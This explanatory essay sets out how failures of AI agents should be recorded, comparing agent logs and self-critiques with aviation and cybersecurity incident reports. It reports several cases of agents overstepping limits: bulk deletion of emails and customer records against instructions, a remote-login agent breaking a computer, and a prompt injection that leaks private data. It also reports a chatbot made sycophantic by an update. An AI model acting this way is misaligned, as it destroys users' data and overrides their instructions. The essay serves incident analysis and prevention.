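# Structured Incident Records for Failures of AI Agents

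## What counts as a record of an agent failure

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a code shell or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Unlike a plain chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can also send an email, change a file or place an order, so a mistake can take effect before anyone has read the output. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists writing research reports, making online purchases and developing software among the tasks agents can already do.

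An agent's failure may leave three kinds of text: a log that software stores, a note that the agent writes for its own next attempt, and a report that people write for other people.

### The parts of an agent, and one small failure

In an invented case, a florist with a web shop pays a software firm for an agent that manages her customer list. One evening she types, "Clean up the duplicates." The agent searches for entries that share an email address and finds 60. With one command, it keeps the oldest entry for each address and deletes the other 32. Nine of the deleted entries were for real customers who shared an email address with family. Four of them had flowers due the next morning. The flowers do not go out, and the florist refunds the orders.

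Every part of the agent could have had a hand in this. The language model takes in text and produces text; here search results went in and a delete command came out. The model treated a shared email address as proof of a single customer. (Verbs like "treated" describe its output. Ezell and colleagues sort such errors under cognitive headings and add that the headings imply no human-like mental state.)

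The model also received a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every use of its product. The software firm's prompt included a line about finishing jobs without needless questions. A single line can strongly affect a model's behavior. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok, led it to raise an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

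The scaffolding, which some writers call the harness, is the code around the model that assembles its inputs, runs its tool calls and filters its outputs. The florist's scaffolding passed on only the first 50 lines of any search result, so the model did not receive the warning on line 61 that some of the entries had open orders. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example from programming, in which an agent leaves a bug in place because it does not observe all the error messages in the terminal.

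The agent's tools and credentials (the keys and passwords that let it into other systems) also matter. The delete tool removed entries permanently, and the florist's key allowed deletion although the job only required marking entries. Too much access is a common problem. In another case, an agent with remote login to its user's machine made changes that left the computer unusable.

The last part is memory, the text that the scaffolding saves from one session and gives the model in a later one. A week earlier, the florist had asked to see a list before anything was deleted, but the scaffolding dropped that request when it shortened its notes to save space. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which a researcher at Meta told an email agent to suggest deletions but take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system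 dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting her messages in bulk.

### The log, the self-critique and the incident record

An agent's trajectory is the sequence of its observations, reasoning and actions in one run. In the florist's case, the trajectory starts with her request, continues through the search, the 50 lines of results and some reasoning, and ends with the delete command. The reasoning is available because many models write text as they work out what to do. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

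An activity log holds more than the trajectory. Ezell and colleagues define it as a record of all the agent's inputs and outputs, and they want developers to store one for each component, with times and identifiers. For example, the warning at line 61 is missing from the trajectory because the model never received it, but a full log shows that it entered the scaffolding and was not passed on. A log does not show which of its thousands of lines mattered.

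A self-critique, which many papers call a reflection, is a short text in which an agent explains its own failure. The scaffolding stores the text and shows it to the agent on later attempts. The florist's agent might write, "I deleted customers who only shared an email address. Next time I will compare names first." This advice is sensible and may well prevent a repeat, but it leaves out the cut-off warning and the overly broad key.

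An incident record is an account of a failure, written in set fields so that people who were not there can compare it with others, check it and act on it. The software firm might enter the date, the product version, the florist's request, the entries lost, the missed deliveries, the 50-line limit and the repair. The florist could also file a record, but it would have less detail. She could report the missed deliveries but not the limit, which she has no way of knowing about. Ezell and colleagues point out that users, outside testers and firms building on someone else's model may all report incidents, but the developer or the deployer (the firm that puts the agent into service) often holds the reasoning traces and system details.

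| | Activity log | Self-critique | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Software, automatically | The agent's own model | Users, deployers, developers or investigators |
| When | During the run | After a failed attempt, before the next | After the event, sometimes long after |
| Who reads it | Engineers and investigators | The same agent | People who were not there, including other firms and regulators |
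| What it is for | Reconstructing what happened | Doing better on the next attempt | Preventing the same failure elsewhere |

The last cell of that table leaves out some disagreement. The literature review in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes proposals whose design choices and policy goals differ and sometimes conflict. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on common standards, aims to support learning across borders. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) want a scheme in which anyone can report, subject to quality standards, so that policymakers and organisations can learn from harms that others have already experienced.

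### Incidents, hazards and near misses

"Failure" is the broadest of these terms. An agent that gets a test problem wrong has failed without harming anyone, and much of what agents write in self-critiques is about such failures. "Incident" is narrower, and the OECD defines it in terms of harm.

In the OECD's definition, which Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out, an AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events. In it, the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

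- injury or other harm to people's health, mental health included;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The florist's loss of four bouquets counts as an incident because Perset and Aranda place financial harm under harm to property, and the definition sets no minimum loss. Deaths and harms of comparable weight fall into a separate category of serious incident. Perset and Aranda also note that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which is a reason to record the florist's loss if the same agent serves ten thousand shops.

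An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. It can be a standing condition, such as the florist's overly broad key, which was a hazard from the day she issued it. Perset and Aranda also count near misses as hazards. A near miss is an event that did no harm but could foreseeably have done so. The deletion would have been a near miss if the florist had noticed the gaps that night and restored the list from a backup in time for the deliveries.

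Older fields define these categories differently, which matters to anyone who borrows their forms or compares their numbers. The Air Force Safety Center's *Rosetta Stone for Space Mishaps* (2024), an unofficial guide to the vocabulary of several US agencies, quotes NASA's rule that an incident is "a mishap or a close call". NASA therefore counts a near miss as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. A NASA close call can include up to $20,000 of damage, or an injury that first aid can treat, provided the worst case would have been a mishap. Under the aviation rule in the same guide, an incident is any occurrence short of an accident that "affects or could affect" safety. Usage varies within AI too. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes "harms or near harms" together. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective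 Near Miss Reporting* (2025), from the research organisation CNA, advises those who run reporting schemes to agree on the meaning of their event categories with the people who report, because misunderstandings hinder accurate reporting.

### Proximate causes, contributing factors and root causes

NASA had the same trouble with the vocabulary of causes. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), a set of training slides, opens with the complaint that the agency's own documents defined "root cause" in several ways, so that two teams could both report a root cause analysis and mean different things by it. (The agency has revised its mishap procedures since, and according to NASA's *Mishap Program Highlights 2024 Milestones and Improvements* (2025) a further version was nearly ready in early 2025. The wordings here are those of 2003.)

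The proximate cause is the last act or fault before the failure. In the florist's case, it is the delete command. NASA also requires that removing or changing the proximate cause would have prevented the outcome. Investigators then ask why the proximate cause occurred, ask the same of each answer, and draw the answers as a tree. They remove a branch if the outcome would still have happened with that one thing corrected.

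The root causes are at the bottom of the tree. NASA describes them as organisational factors or systemic problems, and expects to find several. In its example, the lights go out because a fuse has blown, which is the proximate cause. The fuse blew because of a short circuit, which happened because the maintenance budget was too small to keep the wiring in order. Someone who only replaces the fuse will have to make the same repair again, perhaps in another building. In the florist's case, an investigator might trace the delete command to the missing warning, the missing warning to the 50-line limit, and the limit to a firm that ships new scaffolding without testing it on long results. Her agent's resolution to compare names won't help the firm's other customers, whose warnings the same limit will cut off.

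NASA defines a contributing factor strictly, as a condition that may have helped cause a failure but whose removal alone would not have prevented it. An example is the florist running the job in the evening, when nobody was due to look at the list before the morning's deliveries. Writers on AI agents use the term more loosely, for any condition that made a failure more likely or worse without being the last step before it. Ezell and colleagues use this looser sense, which also covers the system prompt, the memory loss and the 50-line limit.

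The looser sense suits agents better, I would say the evidence suggests, for a technical reason.

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same inputs can lead to a deletion on one run and a question to the user on the next. Removing the florist's delete permission would certainly have prevented the loss, but restoring the missing line to memory would only have made the loss less likely, which a yes-or-no test cannot express. NASA's slides allow for a different kind of doubt, which comes from incomplete evidence. In that case, an analyst may call a cause "probable" if more evidence supports it than contradicts it.

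### Whose cause it is

Everyone involved with the florist's list could agree on every fact in the full log and still name different causes. The company that trained the model may name a training process that rewarded finished jobs over checked ones. The software firm, as deployer, may name its 50-line limit or the missing confirmation step. The florist may name her loose instruction or the key she handed over. All of these can be true together, and several pass the test of whether a correction would have prevented the loss. The test removes false causes from the tree but does not rank the true ones.

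Investigators usually rank causes by who they think can fix them, and some definitions of a root cause include this criterion. NASA's investigators may stop asking why when they reach a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct. TapRooT's *Root Cause Analysis*, from a company that sells training and software for such investigations, gives a definition from the mid-1980s that limits root causes to those "that management has control to fix". Under the US Department of Energy's *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, the analyst selects a single root cause, the one whose correction will prevent recurrence and have the widest effect. Under rules like these, an investigator at the software firm could stop at the model's behaviour because the firm cannot control it, while an investigator at the model developer would start there.

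Ezell and colleagues treat it as useful to record more than one fix for a failure. In their example, an agent sends private data to a stranger because of a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. The agent's builder can clean its inputs better, and someone else can block the websites that carry the malicious text. If a record names only one of these fixes, the party who could make the other won't learn about it from the record.

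The cause an investigator finds also depends on the question they start with. Huang, discussing cases that include the deletion of a customer's records by a coding agent from the company Replit, argues that reviewers of such failures ask who gave the agent too much authority. Huang would instead ask at what level the authority was given. A user approves a task, the software checks single operations, and the harm results from many operations that each looked acceptable. On that view, the cause is the lack of a check on the whole sequence, which an investigator looking for one bad step would not find. Huang's essay generalises that reviewers always ask the wrong question, without a survey of reviews to support this, but the florist's case shows how the point could hold. Her single delete command was within the agent's permissions, and no part of the system compared its result with what she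 had wanted.

The choice of cause is still not arbitrary. If the florist's agent had written that the database was faulty, it would have been wrong no matter who read the record. A stated cause can fail by being false or by being true but useless to its reader.

What should people write down when an agent fails, so that the developer, the deployer and the user can each find the cause they can correct? How do the notes that agents write for themselves compare with the reports that aviation and cybersecurity have developed for the same purpose? Which causes end up in either kind of record, and which are left out? How could a reader tell whether the stated cause is the right one?

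## What aviation and cybersecurity incident reports record

Governments have shared a standard for investigating aircraft accidents since 1951. It is Annex 13 to the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and its thirteenth edition is ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024). Cybersecurity has no comparably unified standard, but a security team recording a breach can draw on a coding scheme from a telephone company, guidance from a US standards institute and public registers of software flaws.

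### The Annex 13 report

Under ICAO's rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Each state must therefore set up an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, and must keep the investigation separate from any proceedings about fault. The authority may not publish the names of the people involved. A state may release witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than the investigation only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations. ICAO is concerned that people will stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used in court.

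The final report has four parts, and the first, factual information, is by far the longest. It has 19 headings, including the history of the flight, injuries, the crew's qualifications, weather, flight recorders, wreckage, and the management of the organisations involved. If information under a heading is unavailable or irrelevant, the investigator has to say so, which lets readers tell whether the information couldn't be found or nobody looked for it.

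In the second part, the analysis, investigators may use only facts recorded in the first. This makes an argument easier to check, since every step should lead back to a numbered paragraph of evidence. The third part, the conclusions, lists findings, causes and contributing factors, "both the immediate and the deeper systemic" ones. Safety recommendations come last. A state that receives one has 90 days to reply with what action it has taken, what it is considering, or why it will take none.

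ICAO defines a contributing factor as something whose absence "would have reduced the probability" of the event or made its consequences less severe. This definition is looser than NASA's 2003 rule and close to the way Ezell and colleagues use the term for AI agents. The florist's instruction that dropped out of her agent's memory would count as a contributing factor. States may list causes, contributing factors or both, so the same condition can appear as a cause in one country's report and a contributing factor in another's, which can skew counts of causes across countries.

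ICAO also separates early notice from explanation. The first notification goes out with whatever is known, and missing details follow. The final report should appear within twelve months if possible. Before that, investigators send a draft to the other states concerned, which usually have 30 days to comment. If they and the investigators cannot agree on a technical point, the comment can be appended to the report. If significant new evidence appears after publication, investigators have to reopen the investigation.

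Investigators can treat aviation events without a crash the same way as accidents. ICAO defines a serious incident as one with a high probability of an accident, and notes that it differs from an accident "only in the result". States must investigate serious incidents involving aircraft above 2,250 kg.

### What the recorders supply

Much of the factual part of an aviation report relies on devices that were recording at the time. A flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, and a cockpit voice recorder stores sound. Neither recording depends on what the crew remember or wish had happened.

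On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug came off. A door plug is a panel that fills an exit opening the airline does not use. The aircraft landed safely, and seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, published its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, in 2025.

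The flight data recorder registered the loss of cabin pressure at 17:12:33, as the aircraft passed about 14,830 feet. Its data also show that the aircraft kept climbing to 16,320 feet, began its descent about a minute after the pressure dropped, and landed at 17:26:46. The pilots could not have recalled these figures from memory. In interviews, they described things the recorder could not capture, such as the bang, the headset that nearly came off, and their reasons for each decision. The NTSB matched the interviews to the recorded times to establish the sequence of events.

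The NTSB also used recorded data to investigate a warning light for the pressurisation system, which had come on during four earlier flights, two of them in the two days before the accident. It found no evidence that the light was related to the plug. The pressure controllers had stored the same fault code each time, and their manufacturer found the code consistent with an intermittent microchip failure. For the two most recent flights, a separate recorder that airlines use for routine monitoring showed normal cabin pressure throughout. The NTSB added that a small leak could have gone unrecorded if the system had been able to compensate for it.

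The voice recorder was less useful. It kept only the last two hours of sound and continued running at the gate. The airline's manual included an instruction for crews to cut its power after an accident, but nobody did so in time, so the surviving audio starts more than an hour after landing.

The missing audio mattered most in establishing how the crew communicated. After the descent, both pilots took off their oxygen masks, heard a loud noise in their headsets and put the masks back on. The noise came from the mask microphones, which were still on because neither pilot had completed the procedure to switch them off. Without the audio, investigators had to rely on recollection for what the pilots said to each other and which calls from the cabin got through. The NTSB repeated its call for recorders that keep 25 hours of audio and asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator,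 to require procedures for saving recordings.

Despite the lost data, investigators could still determine why the plug came off from the metal and from a factory's records from four months earlier. An AI agent's activity log may be the only evidence of what happened, so a short retention period could hinder an investigation much more.

### From missing bolts to training and oversight

Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upward, but the NTSB's laboratory found that all four were missing before it moved. The bolt holes had none of the contact damage that bolts would have caused if the plug had forced its way past them. Faint washer marks showed that someone had once fitted the hardware, and lines of dust and petroleum jelly near the seal showed that the plug had crept upward over earlier flights. A Boeing engineering review concluded that one of the two lower bolts would have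 held it.

In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five faulty rivets beside the plug. The repair team could reach the rivets only by opening the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which lists the steps for putting parts back and calls for an inspection afterwards. A manager noted in the factory's tracking tool on 17 September that any removal needed this record first, but nobody created one.

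The plug was open by the next morning. On the evening of 19 September somebody closed it, and a photograph that workers texted each other showed it shut with the bolts missing from all three visible positions. The NTSB notes in its press release *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that none of the specialists responsible for this work were on shift. Because there was no removal record, nothing prompted an inspector to check the closure. An inspector signed off a related job the following day, but she was confirming that earlier steps had signatures, which did not involve looking at the aircraft.

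Investigators never learned who opened the plug or why that person made no record. The door manager and four members of his team had logged in at the aircraft that morning, but none said they knew. The NTSB states that it therefore could not determine whether the people involved had enough training to understand the record's purpose.

Investigators instead examined the conditions in which the door team worked. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and covered when a record was unnecessary more fully than when one was required. The team's on-the-job training had no task list and no grading. The one team member with experience opening these plugs was on leave, and the four others investigators interviewed had never opened one. Problems with compliance went back at least ten years. Boeing had proposed corrective actions and the FAA had accepted them, but they had not worked.

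An NTSB report usually ends its conclusions with a statement of probable cause, which is much narrower than the list of findings before it. Here the agency gave the probable cause as the separation of the plug "due to Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance, and oversight". It named the FAA's weak surveillance, which had not made Boeing fix a recurring problem, as a contributing factor. Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB, 2025) quoted the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, as saying that "an accident like this only happens when there are multiple system failures."

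The evidence gets weaker as this chain gets longer. Marks in metal support the finding about the bolts, which is hard to doubt. The finding about training rests on a judgement that poor instructions and thin training made this kind of mistake more likely. That is reasonable, but nobody can test whether it holds for the person who made the mistake. Boeing's records show 62 documented cases since 2018 in which workers opened or removed a plug and did the paperwork. These cases don't establish that the instruction usually worked, because a search of the paperwork cannot find openings that workers didn't document.

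Only some of the recommendations depend on the training explanation. The NTSB asked Boeing to provide a clearer instruction and recurrent training, but also to finish certifying a design enhancement for the plugs and offer it for aircraft in service.

### Voluntary reports and what their numbers mean

Full investigations are too expensive for the thousands of errors that end without harm. In the United States, many of these are reported to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA funds. ASRS grew out of the crash of TWA flight 514, which descended too early towards Washington's Dulles airport in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. Some weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had a similar incident and reported it to their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

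Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all file reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* reproduces the FAA rule that spares someone who reports their own violation a fine or a suspended licence if four conditions are met. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must have had no finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must have filed within ten days of the event or of learning about it. The FAA can still make a finding of violation, which stays on the pilot's record, according to AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. AOPA also notes that the protection holds even if the FAA heard about the event from somebody else first.

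Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They give every report a broad category, merge reports of the same event, and choose some for full analysis. For those, they fill in coded fields, such as the reporter's job, the type of operation, what went wrong, the contributing factors and the result. The codes make the reports searchable, and the reporter's narrative keeps details that the codes don't cover. An analyst may also telephone the reporter to clarify a point, which can give such a scheme an advantage over a recorder. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, which argues for systems of this type, emphasizes that they let analysts ask why a person erred and often get an answer.

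The call has to happen early because, once the analysis is complete, staff return the identifying strip to the reporter, remove names from the data and destroy the original report. People trust the system partly because of this, but later researchers cannot check a coded record against the original report.

The NASA briefing puts total intake at 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, with 106,087 in that year alone. These figures cannot give an accident or error rate. The number of reports on any problem is the product of three quantities:

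$$\text{reports} = \text{flights} \times \text{events per flight} \times \text{share of events that someone reports}$$

ASRS data show how many incidents were reported, but not how many occurred. Suppose that two airports handle the same number of flights. The first has 40 runway mix-ups and staff report half of them, which makes 20 reports. The second has 80 mix-ups and staff report one in eight, which makes 10, so the more dangerous airport appears safer. Report counts also depend on how much flying takes place. ASRS intake fell from 107,879 reports in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop is not evidence that airmanship improved.

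The share of incidents that people report also changes for reasons unrelated to how often incidents occur. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, from an online encyclopaedia of aviation safety, warns against statistical claims based on report numbers alone. It adds that automatic flight-data monitoring may change what crews choose to report. The ASRS database is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. NASA uses it to identify hazards and alert people who can fix them, such as the operator of an airport with a confusing taxiway marking.

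### Coding human error at four levels

A database of narratives needs a common list of causes before anyone can compare its entries. The best-known list in aviation is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for US military aviation and published through the FAA in 2000. They built it on the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents need failures in several layers of an organisation at once. Its four levels are:

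- unsafe acts, which are errors (of skill, decision or perception) and violations of rules;
- preconditions for unsafe acts, such as fatigue, poor coordination or a lack of readiness for the task;
- unsafe supervision, which covers inadequate oversight, badly planned work, known problems that a supervisor left alone, and supervisors' own violations;
- organisational influences, meaning the way a company manages its resources, its climate and its processes.

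A coder could place the closing of the door plug without its bolts at the first level. The inexperience of the available workers belongs at the second, the decision to go ahead without a qualified worker at the third, and the 50-page instruction at the fourth. The ten-year history of ignored paperwork is harder to place. Two coders who both read the report correctly might classify it differently, one as a known problem that supervisors did not correct and the other as a faulty organisational process.

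Researchers measure how often this happens with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two coders with what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85 per cent of cases and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, kappa is 0.7. Wiegmann and Shappell's own test on US commercial aviation accidents from the 1990s gave a kappa of about 0.7, which researchers usually call good. Independent results have been less favourable. In 2010 Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock had coders apply an Australian military version of the system to air traffic incidents, and found agreement too low to rely on. A 2015 review by Tara Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell judged the system reliable overall, although two of the three reviewers had invented it and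 the studies they reviewed measured agreement in different ways.

Even perfect agreement would show only that coders read a narrative the same way. If the investigator never asked about staffing, for example, every coder will agree that staffing is absent from the narrative.

### Coding a breach

Cybersecurity's nearest counterpart is VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which the US telecoms company Verizon published so that organisations could describe breaches in the same terms. A VERIS coder records who acted (the actor), what they did (the action), what they did it to (the asset) and how that affected the asset (the attribute).

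In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's Exchange Online, a cloud email service, and read the mail of officials at the US State and Commerce Departments, among others. They used one of Microsoft's signing keys to forge authentication tokens, the digital passes that a service issues to users who have logged in.

| VERIS question | Entry for the State Department's breach |
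|---|---|
| Actor | External; state-affiliated; motive espionage |
| Action | Hacking; a stolen signing key used to forge tokens |
| Asset | Mail server, hosted by an outside provider |
| Attribute | Confidentiality; about 60,000 emails taken |

The coder also enters a timeline, the victim's industry and size, and how the breach was discovered. Many fields allow the value "Unknown", so the coder can record that something happened without inventing the details. The coder can also mark an incident as a near miss.

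Other actions on the list include malware, misuse, physical theft and error, so the scheme covers an employee who sends a file to the wrong person as well as a spy. VERIS can also record the control that failed and the corrective action, but it is strongest at describing the event. The table above could be correct and still leave out why Microsoft's systems accepted the forged tokens.

Whether discovery is recorded as internal or external also depends on who fills in the record. The State Department found the intrusion in its own logs, which a coder would enter as internal discovery, but Microsoft heard about it from a customer, which would be external discovery.

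The VERIS project also maintains the VERIS Community Database (VCDB), a public collection of thousands of incidents that volunteers code from news stories and official disclosures. Sectors with strong disclosure laws, such as US healthcare, account for a large share of these incidents, so VCDB's counts have the same weakness as those of ASRS.

### Evidence, names and the duty to report

Someone has to keep the evidence behind these fields. The main US guidance on this is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose third revision appeared in April 2025. NIST recommends that organisations establish what happened and its root cause, and record what investigators do during the response. It also recommends collecting incident data and metadata so that a later reader can tell where each item came from (its provenance) and that nobody has altered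 it (its integrity).

The earlier revision of NIST's guidance had teams discuss lessons in a meeting after the incident. NIST now treats improvement as continuous and advises teams to share lessons as soon as they identify them, because recovery from a large breach can take months. The guidance is voluntary for most organisations. It sets no fixed format for a final report, and no outside body checks whether the stated root cause is right.

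Cybersecurity also has separate records for software flaws, as opposed to attacks. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. A related list, CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), names the kinds of mistake that produce these flaws. For example, CVE-2014-0160 is the Heartbleed bug in the OpenSSL encryption library. The US vulnerability database lists it under CWE-125, a weakness in which a program reads past the end of its allotted memory.

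Keeping a flaw's identifier separate from its classification lets people name the flaw before they understand it. Defenders need an identifier on the first day so they can be sure they are all patching the same flaw. The classification may take longer, may change with further analysis, and may list several weaknesses for a single flaw. If the identifier included the classification, every correction would change the identifier and break existing references to it. Records of agent failures could likewise give each event an identifier that stays the same even if the explanation of its cause changes.

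Reporting to the government is the least settled part of cybersecurity incident reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule under which companies in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare would have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and moved its target to May 2026. Companies have no duty to report under CIRCIA until a final rule takes effect. The draft includes fields for the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, their techniques and the victim's defences, and it would require companies to preserve data for two years.

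### A review that never found the technical cause

The Exchange Online intrusion also received something close to an Annex 13 investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts that the US government modelled loosely on the NTSB, published its review in 2024. The Board could not compel evidence and relied on cooperation, which Microsoft gave.

The Board could not establish how the hackers had obtained the signing key. Microsoft had worked through 46 hypotheses without finding an answer. In September 2023, the company said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a snapshot of memory that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft later found no crash dump that contained the key. It told the Board in November that its account was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the Board had asked repeatedly.

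The Board still called the intrusion preventable, for reasons that don't depend on how the key got out. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped after a replacement caused an outage and did not set up an automatic process. A separate flaw let a key meant for consumer accounts sign tokens for government and business accounts. Microsoft's monitoring did not catch the forged tokens, but the State Department noticed strange access to its mail with the help of detailed logs that it paid extra for. The Board found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

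The comparison with other providers makes this argument stronger than a verdict on culture alone, because it shows that firms in the same business were already following the better practice. The missing step still matters for preventing a repeat, since the route by which the key left Microsoft may remain open. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

### Objections to this way of working

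Investigators know the outcome of an incident, and this affects what they notice. In experiments from 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who had been told the outcome of an event rated it as more predictable than people who had not. An investigator may therefore blame someone for missing a sign that meant little at the time. The best defence is to record what people could have known at each moment. For example, the NTSB measured the gap that the rising door plug would have left on the outside of the fuselage at well under an inch. It concluded that a routine preflight inspection would not have caught this, so the pilots should not be blamed for missing it.

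Hindsight is harder to remove from the organisational findings. Boeing's paperwork problems were visible, since they had been on file for a decade. But a large manufacturer has many instructions that people follow badly, and most never lead to an accident. A fair test would compare the removal instruction with the others, but accident investigations rarely include such a comparison.

A second complaint is that investigators stop looking when they reach a cause that suits them. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2009 that investigation manuals lead investigators to the causes the manuals already list, a pattern they called "what-you-look-for-is-what-you-find". Companies have their own reasons to stop early. During the door plug investigation, a Boeing executive told reporters that the crew who move aircraft out of the factory had closed the plug. When investigators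 went through the timeline with her at a hearing, she agreed that the interviews did not identify who had closed it. Microsoft's crash dump is a similar case. In both cases, someone outside the company had the evidence and the standing to challenge its account. This is the practical argument for using independent investigators and letting the parties comment on a draft.

Lawyers can also distort the record. US companies often hire forensic investigators through outside counsel so that the findings may count as privileged and stay out of court. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators and found that counsel sometimes tell investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a final report at all. The company then lacks a document it could have learned from. In aviation, the law protects the record, and CIRCIA limits how reports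 can be used in litigation. Such protection can conflict with the interests of people hurt in an accident, who may want the same evidence for a claim. ICAO lets each state decide how to balance the two.

The remedies for under-reporting are well known but incomplete. Immunity brings in reports that nobody would otherwise file, as the volume at ASRS suggests, but it excludes accidents and deliberate acts. Mandatory reporting covers those but tends to produce cautious, minimal answers. Neither captures events that nobody noticed. Most Exchange Online customers could not have found the 2023 intrusion in their own logs, because the log details that revealed it came only with a more expensive licence.

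The table below compares the main fields. ICAO's fields are binding on states, with some room for national differences. ASRS reports are voluntary, and NASA's analysts code them. VERIS is a shared format without legal force, and NIST's entries are recommendations.

| Field | ICAO final report | NASA ASRS record | VERIS record | NIST SP 800-61, revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the event | Operator, aircraft, place and date | Names and other identifying data removed | Incident number, victim, year | Left to the organisation |
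| What happened | History of the flight | Narrative and coded anomaly | Actor, action, asset, attribute | Analysis of what took place |
| Machine evidence | Recorders, wreckage, tests | None needed | None needed | Data and metadata, with integrity and provenance preserved |
| Harm | Injuries and damage | Coded result | Attribute affected; impact optional | Estimated magnitude |
| Causes | Causes or contributing factors, immediate and systemic | Contributing factors | Failed control, optional | Root cause |
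| Organisation | Management, resources, regulator | Where the reporter mentions it | Victim's industry and size | Through lessons learned |
| Unknown information | Note under the heading | Analyst may call the reporter | "Unknown" as a value | No set form |
| Remedy | Recommendations, with a reply due in 90 days | Alert to whoever can fix the hazard | Corrective action, optional | Improvements, shared as teams find them |

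## What a record of an agent failure should contain

None of the forms in that table has a place for a prompt, a tool call or the text a model wrote before it acted. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) similarly argues that incident response frameworks such as NIST's SP 800-61 don't adequately deal with "unobservable decision rationales", meaning that nobody can see why an AI system chose one action over another.

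Ezell and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for filling the gap. They list the kinds of cause an agent failure can have and identify the information that would reveal each kind. They then separate what belongs in the report from what should be stored for investigators to request.

### Three groups of causes

Ezell and colleagues work in the same human-factors tradition as HFACS and treat a failure as the end of a chain of causes. Cognitive errors come just before the harm, and they arise from features of the agent's design (system factors) and of the particular task (contextual factors).

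System factors stay the same from one use to the next, so a single one can cause a whole class of failures. They include the training data, the feedback that people or other models gave during training, the learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding. If users reward agreeable answers over correct ones, for example, the model may learn to flatter. Learning methods, the procedures developers use to adjust a model, can make it lose an ability it had before.

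Even the company that built a model can have trouble identifying a system factor. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the system, but it could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A form with a single "cause" field would have no good place for this explanation.

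Contextual factors concern the task, the tools and the information. A task may be vague ("write a concise summary" is vaguer than "write three sentences"), short of time or money, or in conflict with another instruction. Tools may be unavailable, faulty, insecure or more powerful than the job requires. Information may be missing, wrong or planted by an attacker. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually gives good advice because it can look up past orders. When the order system limits the number of requests, the agent can't get the history and gives generic advice. The model is the same in both cases, so an investigator who looked only at the model would miss the cause.

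Cognitive errors are flaws in the agent's outputs and behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues sort them into four stages. Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments through Stripe, a payment company, to a website:

- Observation: the assistant overlooks a part of the existing code that receives requests, and plans a duplicate.
- Understanding: it misses that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly, and writes no code for that.
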